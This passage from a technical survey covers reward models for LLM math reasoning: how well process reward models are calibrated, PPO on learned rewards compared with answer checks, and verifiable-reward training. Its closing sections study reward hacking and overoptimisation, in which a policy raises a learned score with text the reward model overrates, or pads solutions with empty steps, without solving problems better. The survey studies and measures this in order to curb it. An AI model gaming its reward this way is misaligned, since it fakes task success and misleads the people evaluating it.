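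*InfAlign* (2024) uses "calibrated" in a different sense, in which a score of 0.9 means that a response beats 90% of the starting model's responses to the same prompt. A reward model trained on helpfulness preferences was not calibrated in this sense on most of ten prompts, and the size of the error varied with the prompt. On a hard math problem, a solution could beat 90% of the others and still be wrong.

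### When calibration matters

Calibration matters little for best-of-N. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that best-of-N selects the same solution after any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order.

Calibration matters slightly more if the scores are added up, as in the weighted vote that Uesato and colleagues used. Suppose two samples that answer 12 score 0.6 each and one that answers 10 scores 0.9. The vote goes to 12, by 1.2 to 0.9. If the model had output the square of each score, 10 would have won by 0.81 to 0.72. The effect is probably small in practice, because voting lowered final-answer error by only about one percentage point compared with taking the highest-scoring sample.

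Calibration matters more when a search uses a threshold. A search that discards every step scoring below 0.5 will behave very differently depending on whether 0.5 means a 50% or a 20% chance of being right. Some of the difference between strict and lenient PRMs may come from where their scores lie relative to the threshold.

The score can also decide how many solutions to sample. If each sample has a chance p of being right, the number needed for a chance C of at least one right solution is

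n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99 and p = 0.9, two samples are enough. If the true chance is 0.6, two samples give only an 84% chance of at least one correct answer, and reaching 99% takes six. Park and colleagues tested this rule on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH test problems, with a limit of 64 samples. The uncalibrated PRM overestimated the chance of success so much that the rule drew about one sample per problem. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 22.8% of the problems, no better than with a single try, while always using 64 samples solved 47.6%. After recalibration, the rule reached 46.2% with about 64% of the samples.

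Calibration also matters when a learned score is combined with an answer check. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem that asks for the largest value of an expression in four variables. The policy assumed that all four were equal and got the wrong answer, 3/4, but its steps were fluent and the PRM-based score was 0.736. A correct final answer earns 1, so adding the raw score as a bonus would give this wrong solution most of that reward.

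Their remedy is to subtract the average score of the wrong solutions to the same problem. Here that average was 0.643, which leaves a bonus of 0.093. The PRM can still rank the wrong solutions, but it can't raise their average reward. With GRPO, the full method solved 74.9% of MATH500 problems, compared with 69.7% for an answer check alone. The full method also lowers the score of solutions whose step scores fluctuate, so subtracting the average may not explain the whole gain.

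Subtracting an average helped here because GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, and a constant shared by all of them doesn't help tell which is better. It hurt in the helpfulness experiment because picking the best responses from many prompts depends on differences between prompts, which the subtraction removes.

### Skipping problems with low scores

A reward model can also decide when the policy shouldn't answer. Uesato and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, in a setting called selective prediction. For each problem they took the score of the chosen solution and skipped the problems with the lowest scores. With the SFT policy and a PRM, final-answer error on the remaining problems fell sharply:

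| Problems skipped | Final-answer error on the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 14.1% |
| 30% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 1.5% |

The test set has 1,319 problems, so 14.1% is about 186 wrong answers. Skipping 30% leaves about 923 problems with about 25 wrong answers, so about 160 of the 186 errors were among the 396 skipped problems. The ordering across problems is good but far from perfect, because most of the skipped answers were right. Skipping 50% leaves about ten errors, a few of which could be mistakes in the reference answers.

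The test doesn't show that the scores were calibrated. The researchers set the threshold to skip a given share of problems, not at a particular score such as 0.5. Squaring the score of each chosen solution would have changed the calibration but not their order, so the researchers would have skipped the same problems and found the same error rates. The result depends on scores being comparable across problems, so a pairwise model might do worse.

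Skipping 30% of problems cut the error about fivefold for policies that started from SFT, with either an ORM or a PRM. It cut the error only about threefold for a policy that started with a few worked examples in its prompt and was then trained on an answer check. That policy also had a higher trace error. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when sound steps and right answers go together, but they say this needs more study.

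### How well calibrated are PRMs?

Park and colleagues measured the calibration of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on solutions from six language models. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, then eight continuations from every step. The researchers treated the share of continuations with the right answer as the true chance of success at that step and compared it with the PRM's score. They used MATH500 and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, a much harder US high-school competition.

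Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, measured the same PRM with the same six models, using calibration data that Park and colleagues had released. The table gives the ECE for four of the six models:

| Model that wrote the solutions | MATH500, Park | MATH500, Ma | AIME, Park | AIME, Ma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
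| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The second set of figures is at least 1.5 times as high throughout, so it isn't safe to compare ECE values from different studies. Both studies find that the PRM is overconfident and that it is usually much worse on AIME. Nearly all the error comes from scores that are too high. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, such scores account for 97% of the Brier score that Park and colleagues report.

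Some of this gap arises because success here means a correct final answer, while the PRM was trained to judge whether each step is correct. A correct first step on an AIME problem deserves a score near 1 even if the model that wrote it will almost certainly fail later. The PRM also has no information about which model is writing. Llama-3.2-1B solves 23% of MATH500 in a single try and Qwen-2.5-7B solves 80%, so no single score for the same first step could match both models' chances of success. The figures are therefore better evidence of how well a PRM predicts success than of how well it judges steps.

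Agnihotri and Kapoor avoided both problems by scoring complete solutions and checking their final answers. They also measured calibration during reinforcement learning, on 25,600 solutions that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote over 100 GRPO steps. Their judge, a 27-billion-parameter model with an added output head trained for general decisions, assessed whether each final answer was correct. Its ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 when they read the probability from the same underlying model's next-token predictions. The gap between the reward and the truth stayed stable over the run.

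Calibration was worse on 1,758 training problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge's average score on them was 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were right, so the expected calibration error must have been at least 0.11. In both studies of process reward models, the scores were least reliable on hard problems.

### Causes of miscalibration

Automatic step labels are one reason a score can differ from the chance of being right. Math-Shepherd's hard estimate labels a step good if at least one continuation from it succeeds. If each of eight continuations has a 25% chance of success, the step is labeled good with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. A reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would therefore give the step a score of 0.9 when its chance of success is 25%. The "at least one" rule causes this mismatch. An ORM trained on yes/no labels for the final answers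 of many samples can still learn the right probability, because the labels average out.

The balance of right and wrong examples in the training data also affects what a score means. A reward model trained with cross-entropy learns how common correct steps are as well as what they look like. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, or odds of 2.7 to 1. Suppose a policy's steps are correct only half the time but otherwise look like those in the training data. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which should be divided by 2.7 to give about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance of being correct. The bias can also go the other way. Agrawal and colleagues count only 14.2% of PRM800K's whole solutions as correct, so a model trained to judge whole solutions on that data would probably score a strong policy too low.

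A reward model that starts out calibrated can become miscalibrated as PPO changes the policy. If the policy improves, right solutions become more common and the old scores become too low. PPO also steers the policy toward solutions that the reward model overrates, which pushes the average score above the actual share of right solutions. Which effect is larger depends on the run.

### Rescaling the scores

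The easiest remedies adjust the scores after training. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a number T, chosen using labelled examples. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.20 becomes 0.33. This pulls every score towards 0.5, so it would make the top bin in the table of ten solutions better calibrated but the bottom bin worse.

Agnihotri and Kapoor used a Platt fit, which adds an offset:

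new score = σ(a × logit + b)

With a = 1 and b = −1.8, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.60 and a score of 0.20 becomes 0.04, close to the share of correct solutions in each bin. Both values were fitted on 1,024 labelled solutions from other models and then kept fixed, though in tests about a hundred labels were enough. Neither method changes the order of the scores, so neither can improve best-of-N.

Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of right solutions in its bin. This would give the top five solutions in the table the same score, 0.60, so the scores would no longer separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Park and colleagues found that simple corrections like these worked when a PRM's scores were consistently too high or too low, as with the weak Llama-3.2-1B, but typically failed on AIME.

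They instead retrained a small part of the PRM to predict a low, a middle and a high estimate of the chance of success, so a cautious user can act on the low one. With this method, called quantile regression, ECE on AIME fell below 0.10 for all six models. It was 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B, but that model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so a PRM that always output zero would do about as well.

Ma and colleagues used a method based on optimal transport, which learns a full distribution for the chance of success. It cut ECE by an average of about 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, but ECE on AIME was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six models. The method depends on the PRM already ranking solutions well. With another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, it worsened the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 0.14 to 0.22.

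Recalibrated scores still call for caution in reinforcement learning. The PRM that gave wrong solutions an average score of 0.643 in the four-variable problem had already been recalibrated with quantile regression. These corrections are also fitted to solutions from a particular model, but the policy changes during training.

### Soft labels

Soft labels address the cause of the problem by replacing the yes-or-no label with the share of continuations that succeed. A step with a 25% chance of success gets a label near 0.25. With only eight continuations the label is noisy, but the noise averages out over many steps.

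The soft label is still one completer's chance of success, so a score that matches it perfectly can be badly off for correctness.

Soft labels also don't reliably produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem, kept the ones each PRM scored highest, and fine-tuned two policies on them. Hard labels gave higher accuracy on MATH for both policies, 31.5% versus 30.4% for one and 43.8% versus 42.8% for the other. They suggest that hard labels hide some of the noise. But this procedure depends only on how the PRM ranks solutions to the same problem, so it doesn't test which labels give better probabilities.

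### Normalising and whitening rewards

Normalising scores doesn't make them probabilities, though people sometimes confuse it with calibration. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled their scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's samples. A reward of +1 then meant one standard deviation above the starting model's average, even late in training, which made the KL coefficient easier to set. The shift was the same for all problems, so any differences in the zero point between problems remained.

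Whitening also gives scores mean 0 and variance 1, typically within each batch of new samples. Fu and colleagues call it crucial for KwaiYiiMath, both to counter reward hacking and to keep training stable. It stops a drift in the average score from inflating every reward. But the scale changes with each batch, so +1 corresponds to a different raw score each time, and a policy that solved every problem would still get negative rewards for many of its solutions. Normalisation doesn't guarantee stable training either, since at least one run with normalised PRM rewards collapsed.

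### Retraining during reinforcement learning

Retraining the reward model on the current policy's samples directly addresses the problem that the policy changes during training. Ziegler and colleagues collected three quarters of the extra labels by the middle of PPO. For each refit, they started from the original language model with a new output layer and made one pass through all the labels. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on the starting model's samples. On the two style tasks, they preferred the retrained version 50% and 52% of the time, which is no real difference.

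The evidence from math is mixed on whether the reward model needs retraining as the policy changes. Uesato and colleagues retrained it after every round of expert iteration when the policy started from a few worked examples. When the policy started from SFT, they kept the reward model fixed because, to their surprise, retraining had made no significant difference in preliminary experiments. A policy that starts from SFT probably changes less, so the old scores stay valid for longer. Fu and colleagues included solutions from several PPO versions to expose their reward model to more varied text.

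Newer systems update the reward model continuously. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes two of them. PRIME updates its reward model on the policy's new solutions, using only labels for whether the final answer is correct. RL Tango trains the policy together with a verifier that writes out its checks. Labelling new samples this way takes little work if the training problems have reference answers. But in that case an answer check could provide the reward directly, and there would be no reward model to keep calibrated.

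## Does PPO on a learned reward beat training on the answer check?

PPO on a learned reward usually makes a fine-tuned language model better at word problems. Whether it beats training on a plain answer check is less clear, because several of the best-known experiments tried only one of the two. In the experiments from 2022 to 2024 that tried both, final-answer accuracy differed by about five points at most, and the learned reward didn't always do better. It seems to help more with getting the solution steps right, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

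### Gains over fine-tuning alone

KwaiYiiMath comes closest to the classic recipe, because its reward model learned from people's judgements of whole solutions. Fu and colleagues started from a 13-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on written solutions, then trained it on human preferences:

| Test set | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.33% | 73.31% |
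| CMath (Chinese elementary-school problems) | 85.33% | 85.83% |
| KMath (the team's own 188 Chinese problems) | 73.40% | 74.47% |

The gain is 13 problems out of 1,319 on GSM8K and two out of 188 on KMath. Either could be due to chance. A reward based on human judgement should have helped most on KMath, because annotators there graded the working as well as the answer.

The last column also gives the best result from several experiments. The team used both PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The results don't show which method did better, so the gain can't be credited to PPO. The team also didn't train a version on an answer check, so the experiment doesn't show what human preferences added.

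Wang and colleagues got larger gains with Math-Shepherd. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on MetaMATH, an augmented set of training problems, and then ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04. A program derived the labels for both reward models from reference answers, without human grading. The scores below are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

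| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Further fine-tuning on sampled solutions | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an ORM | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with step rewards | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

On GSM8K, PPO with the ORM added about four points for each model, or roughly 50 problems, and step rewards added a little over two more points. These gains are too large and consistent to be due to chance.

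But Wang and colleagues didn't run PPO with the answer check as the reward. The closest comparison is the second row, where they sampled eight solutions to each question and fine-tuned the model on a filtered set of them, much like one round of expert iteration. PPO with a reward model beat this by two to five points on GSM8K, but the two methods differ in training algorithm as well as reward. Wang and colleagues think the second row shows little gain because MetaMATH already includes data collected in a similar way.

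After PPO, these reward models seem to have been much less useful for choosing among solutions. Before PPO, choosing the solution with the highest PRM score out of 256 solved 37.3% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, the majority vote solved 42.3% and choosing by PRM score solved 41.1%, though the PRM kept a one-point lead on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues think the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy.

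### PPO with each reward on the same problems

Havrilla and colleagues ran the comparison that Math-Shepherd lacks. They trained Llama 2 models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One was an answer check, which gave +1 for a right final answer. The other was the score of an ORM, which had itself learned from solutions labelled by comparing their answers with the references. The table shows the share of test problems each model solved with greedy decoding:

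| Training | 7B, after SFT | 13B, after SFT | 7B, no SFT | 13B, no SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41% | 48% | 5% | 3% |
| PPO, answer check | 44% | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| PPO, ORM | 46% | 51% | 29% | 38% |
| Expert iteration, answer check | 48% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| Expert iteration, ORM | 48% | 53% | 28% | 37% |

With PPO, the ORM was two points ahead of the answer check in the first column, tied in the second, and three points behind in the last two, where the models started with only two worked examples. The two-point lead is about 26 problems, so it could be chance, and it disappears with the larger model. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the two rewards were within a point of each other.

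PPO did reach its final accuracy with fewer samples when it used the ORM. A third reward, which gave extra credit for steps that matched the reference solution, did slightly worse than the answer check alone (43% and 50% after SFT). Havrilla and colleagues suspect that it pushed the policy to copy the exact solutions in the training set.

They argue that the choice of reward mattered so little because the policy rarely found new kinds of solution. They gave each 7-billion-parameter model 96 tries per problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. The SFT model solved 72%, and PPO raised this to 77% with the answer check and 79% with the ORM. But a model with half as much SFT already solved 76%. No reward can reinforce a solution the policy never writes, and PPO mostly made the policy more likely to write solutions it could already find.

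Expert iteration did slightly better than PPO after SFT, though it used about ten times as many sampled solutions. Both took about a day to train. PPO usually does better than methods like expert iteration when training on human preferences. Havrilla and colleagues think this is because clipping and the KL penalty stop the policy from exploiting an unreliable reward model. This protection matters less when the reward is a reliable check of the answer.

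### Errors in the working

All of these scores measure only whether the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues also measured trace error, but they used expert iteration rather than PPO.

For each run in the table, the model generated 96 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model helped choose one. This was a PRM for the policies trained on a PRM and for the SFT policy in the last row, and an ORM for the others. The range after each trace error runs from the share that both raters rejected to the share that at least one rejected.

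| Starting policy | Reward in training | Trace error | Final-answer error | Final-answer error, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples | Answer check | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% | 36.4% |
| A few worked examples | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% | 31.5% |
| SFT | Answer check | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% | 35.0% |
| SFT | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% | 31.2% |
| SFT | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% | 34.4% |
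| SFT | None | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% | 41.1% |

In this study's best-known result, training on final answers left a trace error of 12.4%, compared with 5.5% for training on an ORM and 3.8% for the best process-based run. The first two policies started from a few worked examples, and the third started from SFT. Among the policies that started from SFT, the answer check did as well as either learned reward, with a trace error of 3.7%. Imitating written solutions had probably already taught these policies to show sensible working.

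The raters also disagreed a great deal about the 12.4%. Both rejected only 2.1% of the solutions from the answer-check run, or about four in 200, compared with 2.6% from the ORM run. The difference between the runs therefore comes entirely from solutions that one rater rejected and the other passed. If each rater had rejected a random 12.4% of the solutions, both would have rejected about 1.5%, so their agreement on this run was only slightly better than chance. The policy trained on the answer check may well write more doubtful steps, since raters objected to its steps more often, but the two raters did not agree on more errors in its solutions.

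There is better evidence that a reward model can improve the working by choosing between finished solutions. When a majority vote chose the answer, trace error was 11.4% for the SFT policy and 12.1% for SFT followed by training on the answer check. When an ORM chose instead, these fell to 4.4% and 3.7%. All the low figures in the table come from systems that used a reward model at test time, whatever the reward was in training.

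Uesato and colleagues' final-answer results favour learned rewards more clearly than Havrilla and colleagues' do. With greedy decoding, training on an ORM gave a final-answer error about five points lower than training on the answer check when both started from worked examples, and about four points lower when both started from SFT. The gap may come from how the team picked training solutions. Starting from SFT, the answer-check version used a random sample with the right answer for each problem, while the ORM version used the highest-scoring of 96 samples. Uesato and colleagues suggest that an ORM favours solutions that reach the right answer through correct reasoning.

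They also chose the best of the five models from each run by its error on the test set, which makes all the trained policies look slightly better than they are. The differences didn't carry over to harder problems. On prealgebra questions from MATH, every model had a final-answer error between 60% and 70%, with no clear trend by type of reward.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments make different comparisons. Math-Shepherd compares reward models with each other and with plain fine-tuning, while Havrilla and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues compare them with the answer check.

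The comparison depends most on whether the training problems have reference answers. Without them, a learned reward is the only kind available. When reference answers exist, an ORM only approximates the answer check. It can still score solution A to the Tyrion problem above solution B, but it can also score a wrong solution highly, which an answer check with a correct reference won't do.

A learned reward has little room to beat the answer check on final-answer accuracy, because the answer check trains the policy on exactly that measure. A learned reward has more room to improve trace error.

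The starting policy may matter more than either. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the ORM reduced trace error much more when the starting policy was prompted with a few worked examples than when it was trained with SFT. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, the ORM helped PPO only when PPO started from the smaller SFT model. These policies were also weak by today's standards. Havrilla and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter policy solved 48% of GSM8K with greedy decoding, while Fu and colleagues list GPT-4 at 92% in 2023.

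Scores on GSM8K have been close to the ceiling since then. In the same year, Wang and colleagues reached 93.3% with a 67-billion-parameter open model and a PRM that chose among 256 solutions. The audits of the test set found that 2% to 9% of the questions have a wrong answer or unclear wording, so faulty questions may account for a large part of a strong model's remaining errors. GSM8K can no longer separate strong models, and more recent comparisons use MATH and competition problems.

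### Why reasoning models now train mostly on answer checks

Most developers who train a model to reason about math now use the answer check as the reward, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It spread quickly after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and according to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) it has driven most of the recent progress in math and code. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the change as part of a shift in the field's goals from matching human preferences to reasoning.

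An answer check needs no training and takes almost no computing power. It also doesn't become outdated as the policy changes, and developers have collected large sets of math problems with the reference answers it needs.

The most direct recent comparison is by Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on 3,000 problems whose answers a rule-based program could check, and separately on 3,000 problems whose answers it couldn't reliably check. They then measured average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. They used several rewards:

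- **A conventional reward model.** Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, gives a single score without writing any reasoning. The team chose it because it led a public ranking of reward models.
- **An answer check.** Math-Verify is a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equal.
- **A reasoning judge.** A 32-billion-parameter model reads the solution, writes out an assessment and then gives a score. It can work with or without a reference answer.

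| Reward | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Conventional reward model | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Answer check | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Reasoning judge, no reference answer | 41.2% | 43.4% |
| Reasoning judge, with reference answer | 40.9% | 43.2% |

On easily checked problems, the answer check beat Skywork's conventional reward model by about two points, which supports most developers' choice of the check. Training with Athene-RM-8B, another conventional reward model, left the policy worse than it started, at 29.8%. A third, AceMath-7B-RM, specialises in math but did no better than Skywork's.

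The reasoning judge beat the answer check on both sets, even without seeing a reference answer. It has nearly 20 times as many parameters as the policy, but size doesn't explain everything. On the hard-to-check problems, an untrained Qwen3-1.7B judging its own solutions raised accuracy to 38.8%, more than any of the conventional reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Writing out reasoning isn't enough by itself, though, because accuracy reached only 35.7% with a Llama judge of 8 billion parameters.

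The judge's labels came from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, rather than from people. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the policy, had GPT-OSS-120B mark them right or wrong, and trained the judge on a balanced set of 18,774 examples. They used GRPO, with a reward of 1 when the judge's score matched the label. So a learned reward can beat an answer check, at least for a policy this small, but this one is very different from a reward model trained on human labels.

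### Answers that a program can't match

An answer check only works as a reward if it recognises a right answer however the policy writes it. This is much harder for equations, sets and matrices than for GSM8K's whole numbers. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples, the reference answer was −4ni and the model wrote −4in. Math-Verify marked this wrong because the symbols were in a different order and the two answers used different codes for i.

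The team collected 200 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. Two people judged each case, and the team kept the 168 on which they agreed. o3 was right in 94% of these cases and Math-Verify in 6%. These percentages cover only the disagreements, so they don't measure either checker's overall accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B was right 95% of the time, and even a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters was right 92% of the time.

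Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different verifiers on two datasets. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems, many with numerical answers. The Principia Collection has nearly 249,000 graduate-level problems, and every answer is a more complex mathematical object. The table gives average accuracy across several benchmarks:

| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
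|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| General-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for simpler answers, but for complex ones only the strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, worked well. General-verifier, a small model trained specifically to compare answers, matched the human judgements in 83% of the 168 cases, but the policy trained with it ended up worse than the starting model. The comparison might slightly favor GPT-OSS-120B, because the team had also used it to write the problems and took the majority vote of its solutions as the reference answers.

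A model used this way is still an answer check. It tests whether the final answer is equivalent to the reference, so it wouldn't penalize the false sentence in solution B. The judge in the earlier comparison is given the whole solution, so it could penalize that sentence.

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so the judge has to assess the argument itself. DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model released in November 2025, with a verifier that scores the whole argument. Mathematicians graded some of the proofs used to train that verifier. Expert labels are expensive, but no cheap check can replace them for proofs written in ordinary language.

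### Adding step scores to an answer check

With only an answer check, GRPO learns nothing from a problem when the sampled solutions are all right or all wrong. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and writes eight solutions, all eight are wrong 43% of the time. Several recent methods therefore keep the answer check as the main reward and add scores for the steps in each solution.

PRIME keeps updating its reward model during training and scores steps without step labels, using the method from "Free Process Rewards without Process Labels". It combines these scores with the answer check and uses the same kind of baseline as RLOO, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes this as a practical way to get detailed feedback from final answers, but argues that the step scores need to reflect the quality of the steps more faithfully.

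PURE is closer to the older approach because its reward model was trained on human labels. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K, OpenAI's large set of human step labels, and used it to train another copy of the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 8,000 MATH problems.

PURE also changes how step scores turn into credit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the return for a step is the sum of all the rewards from that step onwards. PURE instead uses the lowest score in the solution. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that score as its return, and later steps get nothing. With invented scores for a three-step solution:

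| Step | PRM score | Return if the scores are summed | Return in PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the policy adds a harmless extra step that scores 0.9, the summed return at step 1 rises from 1.9 to 2.8, while PURE's return stays at 0.2. *Stop Summation* (2025), a later paper on the same project, borrows from best-of-N selection the idea of using the lowest score. Pan and colleagues found that the minimum made a policy worse under PPO, but their policy was much smaller and they used the minimum as a single reward for the whole solution.

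Cheng and colleagues trained the same base model with three rewards, and tested it on five sets of problems with greedy decoding:

| Test set | Answer check | Step scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| MATH500 | 79.4% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| AMC | 60.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Minerva Math | 36.8% | 38.2% | 37.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.8% | 44.7% | 44.1% |
| Reported average | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

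The reported averages are weak evidence that human step labels do slightly better than the answer check, or that combining the two does much better. The reported average for human step labels is 49.3%, but the five scores in that column average 48.3%, so one of the figures must be wrong. On the listed scores, the two rewards are level. Combining them gains five points over the answer check, almost entirely from AMC, where the score rises from 60.0% to 82.5%. The AMC scores are consistent with a set of 40 questions, so that rise would be nine questions. On the other four sets, the combined reward beats the answer check by an average of 0.6 points.

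The same table lists a PRIME model with an average of 48.9%, about the same as training on the answer check. Only that model went through SFT first, so the comparison is rough. The step-score run was stable only for a while before the policy began to exploit the reward. Mixing in the answer check at a tenth of the weight kept training stable for 500 steps.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that step scores can help, because they averaged their results over ten runs and tested their method, PROGRS, with each part removed in turn. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the full method beat the answer check by about five points on MATH500. When they stopped subtracting the average PRM score of the wrong solutions, accuracy fell to 67.8%, about two points below the answer check. Three other ways of rewarding steps or ranking solutions by their PRM scores also did worse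 than the answer check, though they were tested with four solutions per problem and the answer check with eight.

PROGRS reached 74.1% with four solutions per problem, while training on the answer check reached 69.7% with 16. Comparing the number of solutions doesn't fully account for the compute PROGRS needs to run a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each one.

The gains were less even with a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS solved 81.5% of MATH500, compared with 77.3% for the better answer-check run, and it also did better on two other sets. But it solved 57.0% of AMC 2023, compared with 66.0% for training on the answer check, and it was slightly behind on both years of AIME.

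## How can the policy raise its score without solving the problem?

The reward model's score is only a proxy for correctness, and PPO trains the policy to raise that score. Early in training, this mostly produces better solutions. Later, the policy finds text that the reward model overrates, and the score keeps rising while accuracy levels off and then falls. This is called overoptimisation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats it as the measurable part of reward hacking, which also includes any other way of gaining reward that the people who set the reward wouldn't endorse.

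### The overoptimisation curve

To find the point where more training starts to do harm, researchers need to measure the true quality of the policy's text throughout training, and paying people to judge it all would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then ran PPO on a proxy, without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score as well. The prompts were general instructions rather than math problems.

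They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. This formula fitted the gain in the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks where the slope is zero:

α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

At that distance the gain is β × d. It falls back to zero at ln d = α/β, which is e (about 2.7) times as far from the starting model, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Here is the curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5:

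| Distance d | KL divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

The proxy score keeps rising after the true score peaks, so it doesn't show when to stop training. The true score is fairly flat near its peak, though, so stopping somewhat early loses little. The formula fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

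For best-of-N, the gain was d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). The team proposed this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models left α almost unchanged under PPO but lowered β. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

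Gao, Schulman and Hilton discuss two main causes of the gap between score and true quality, the first of which is noise in the score. Suppose the true quality of responses has a variance of 1 and the reward model adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5. A response that scores 3 points above average is then only 3 × 1/1.5 = 2 points better on average, because part of a high score is usually noise. This slows the gain in true quality but can't reverse it. They attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the policy moving away from the text the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, but that stops being true at some length.

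*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. On math problems with step rewards, performance can fall much more abruptly.

### Padding solutions with empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH. In every run, a right answer earned a reward of 5. Some runs added an ORM's score for the whole solution or a PRM's score for every step, each with a weight of 1.

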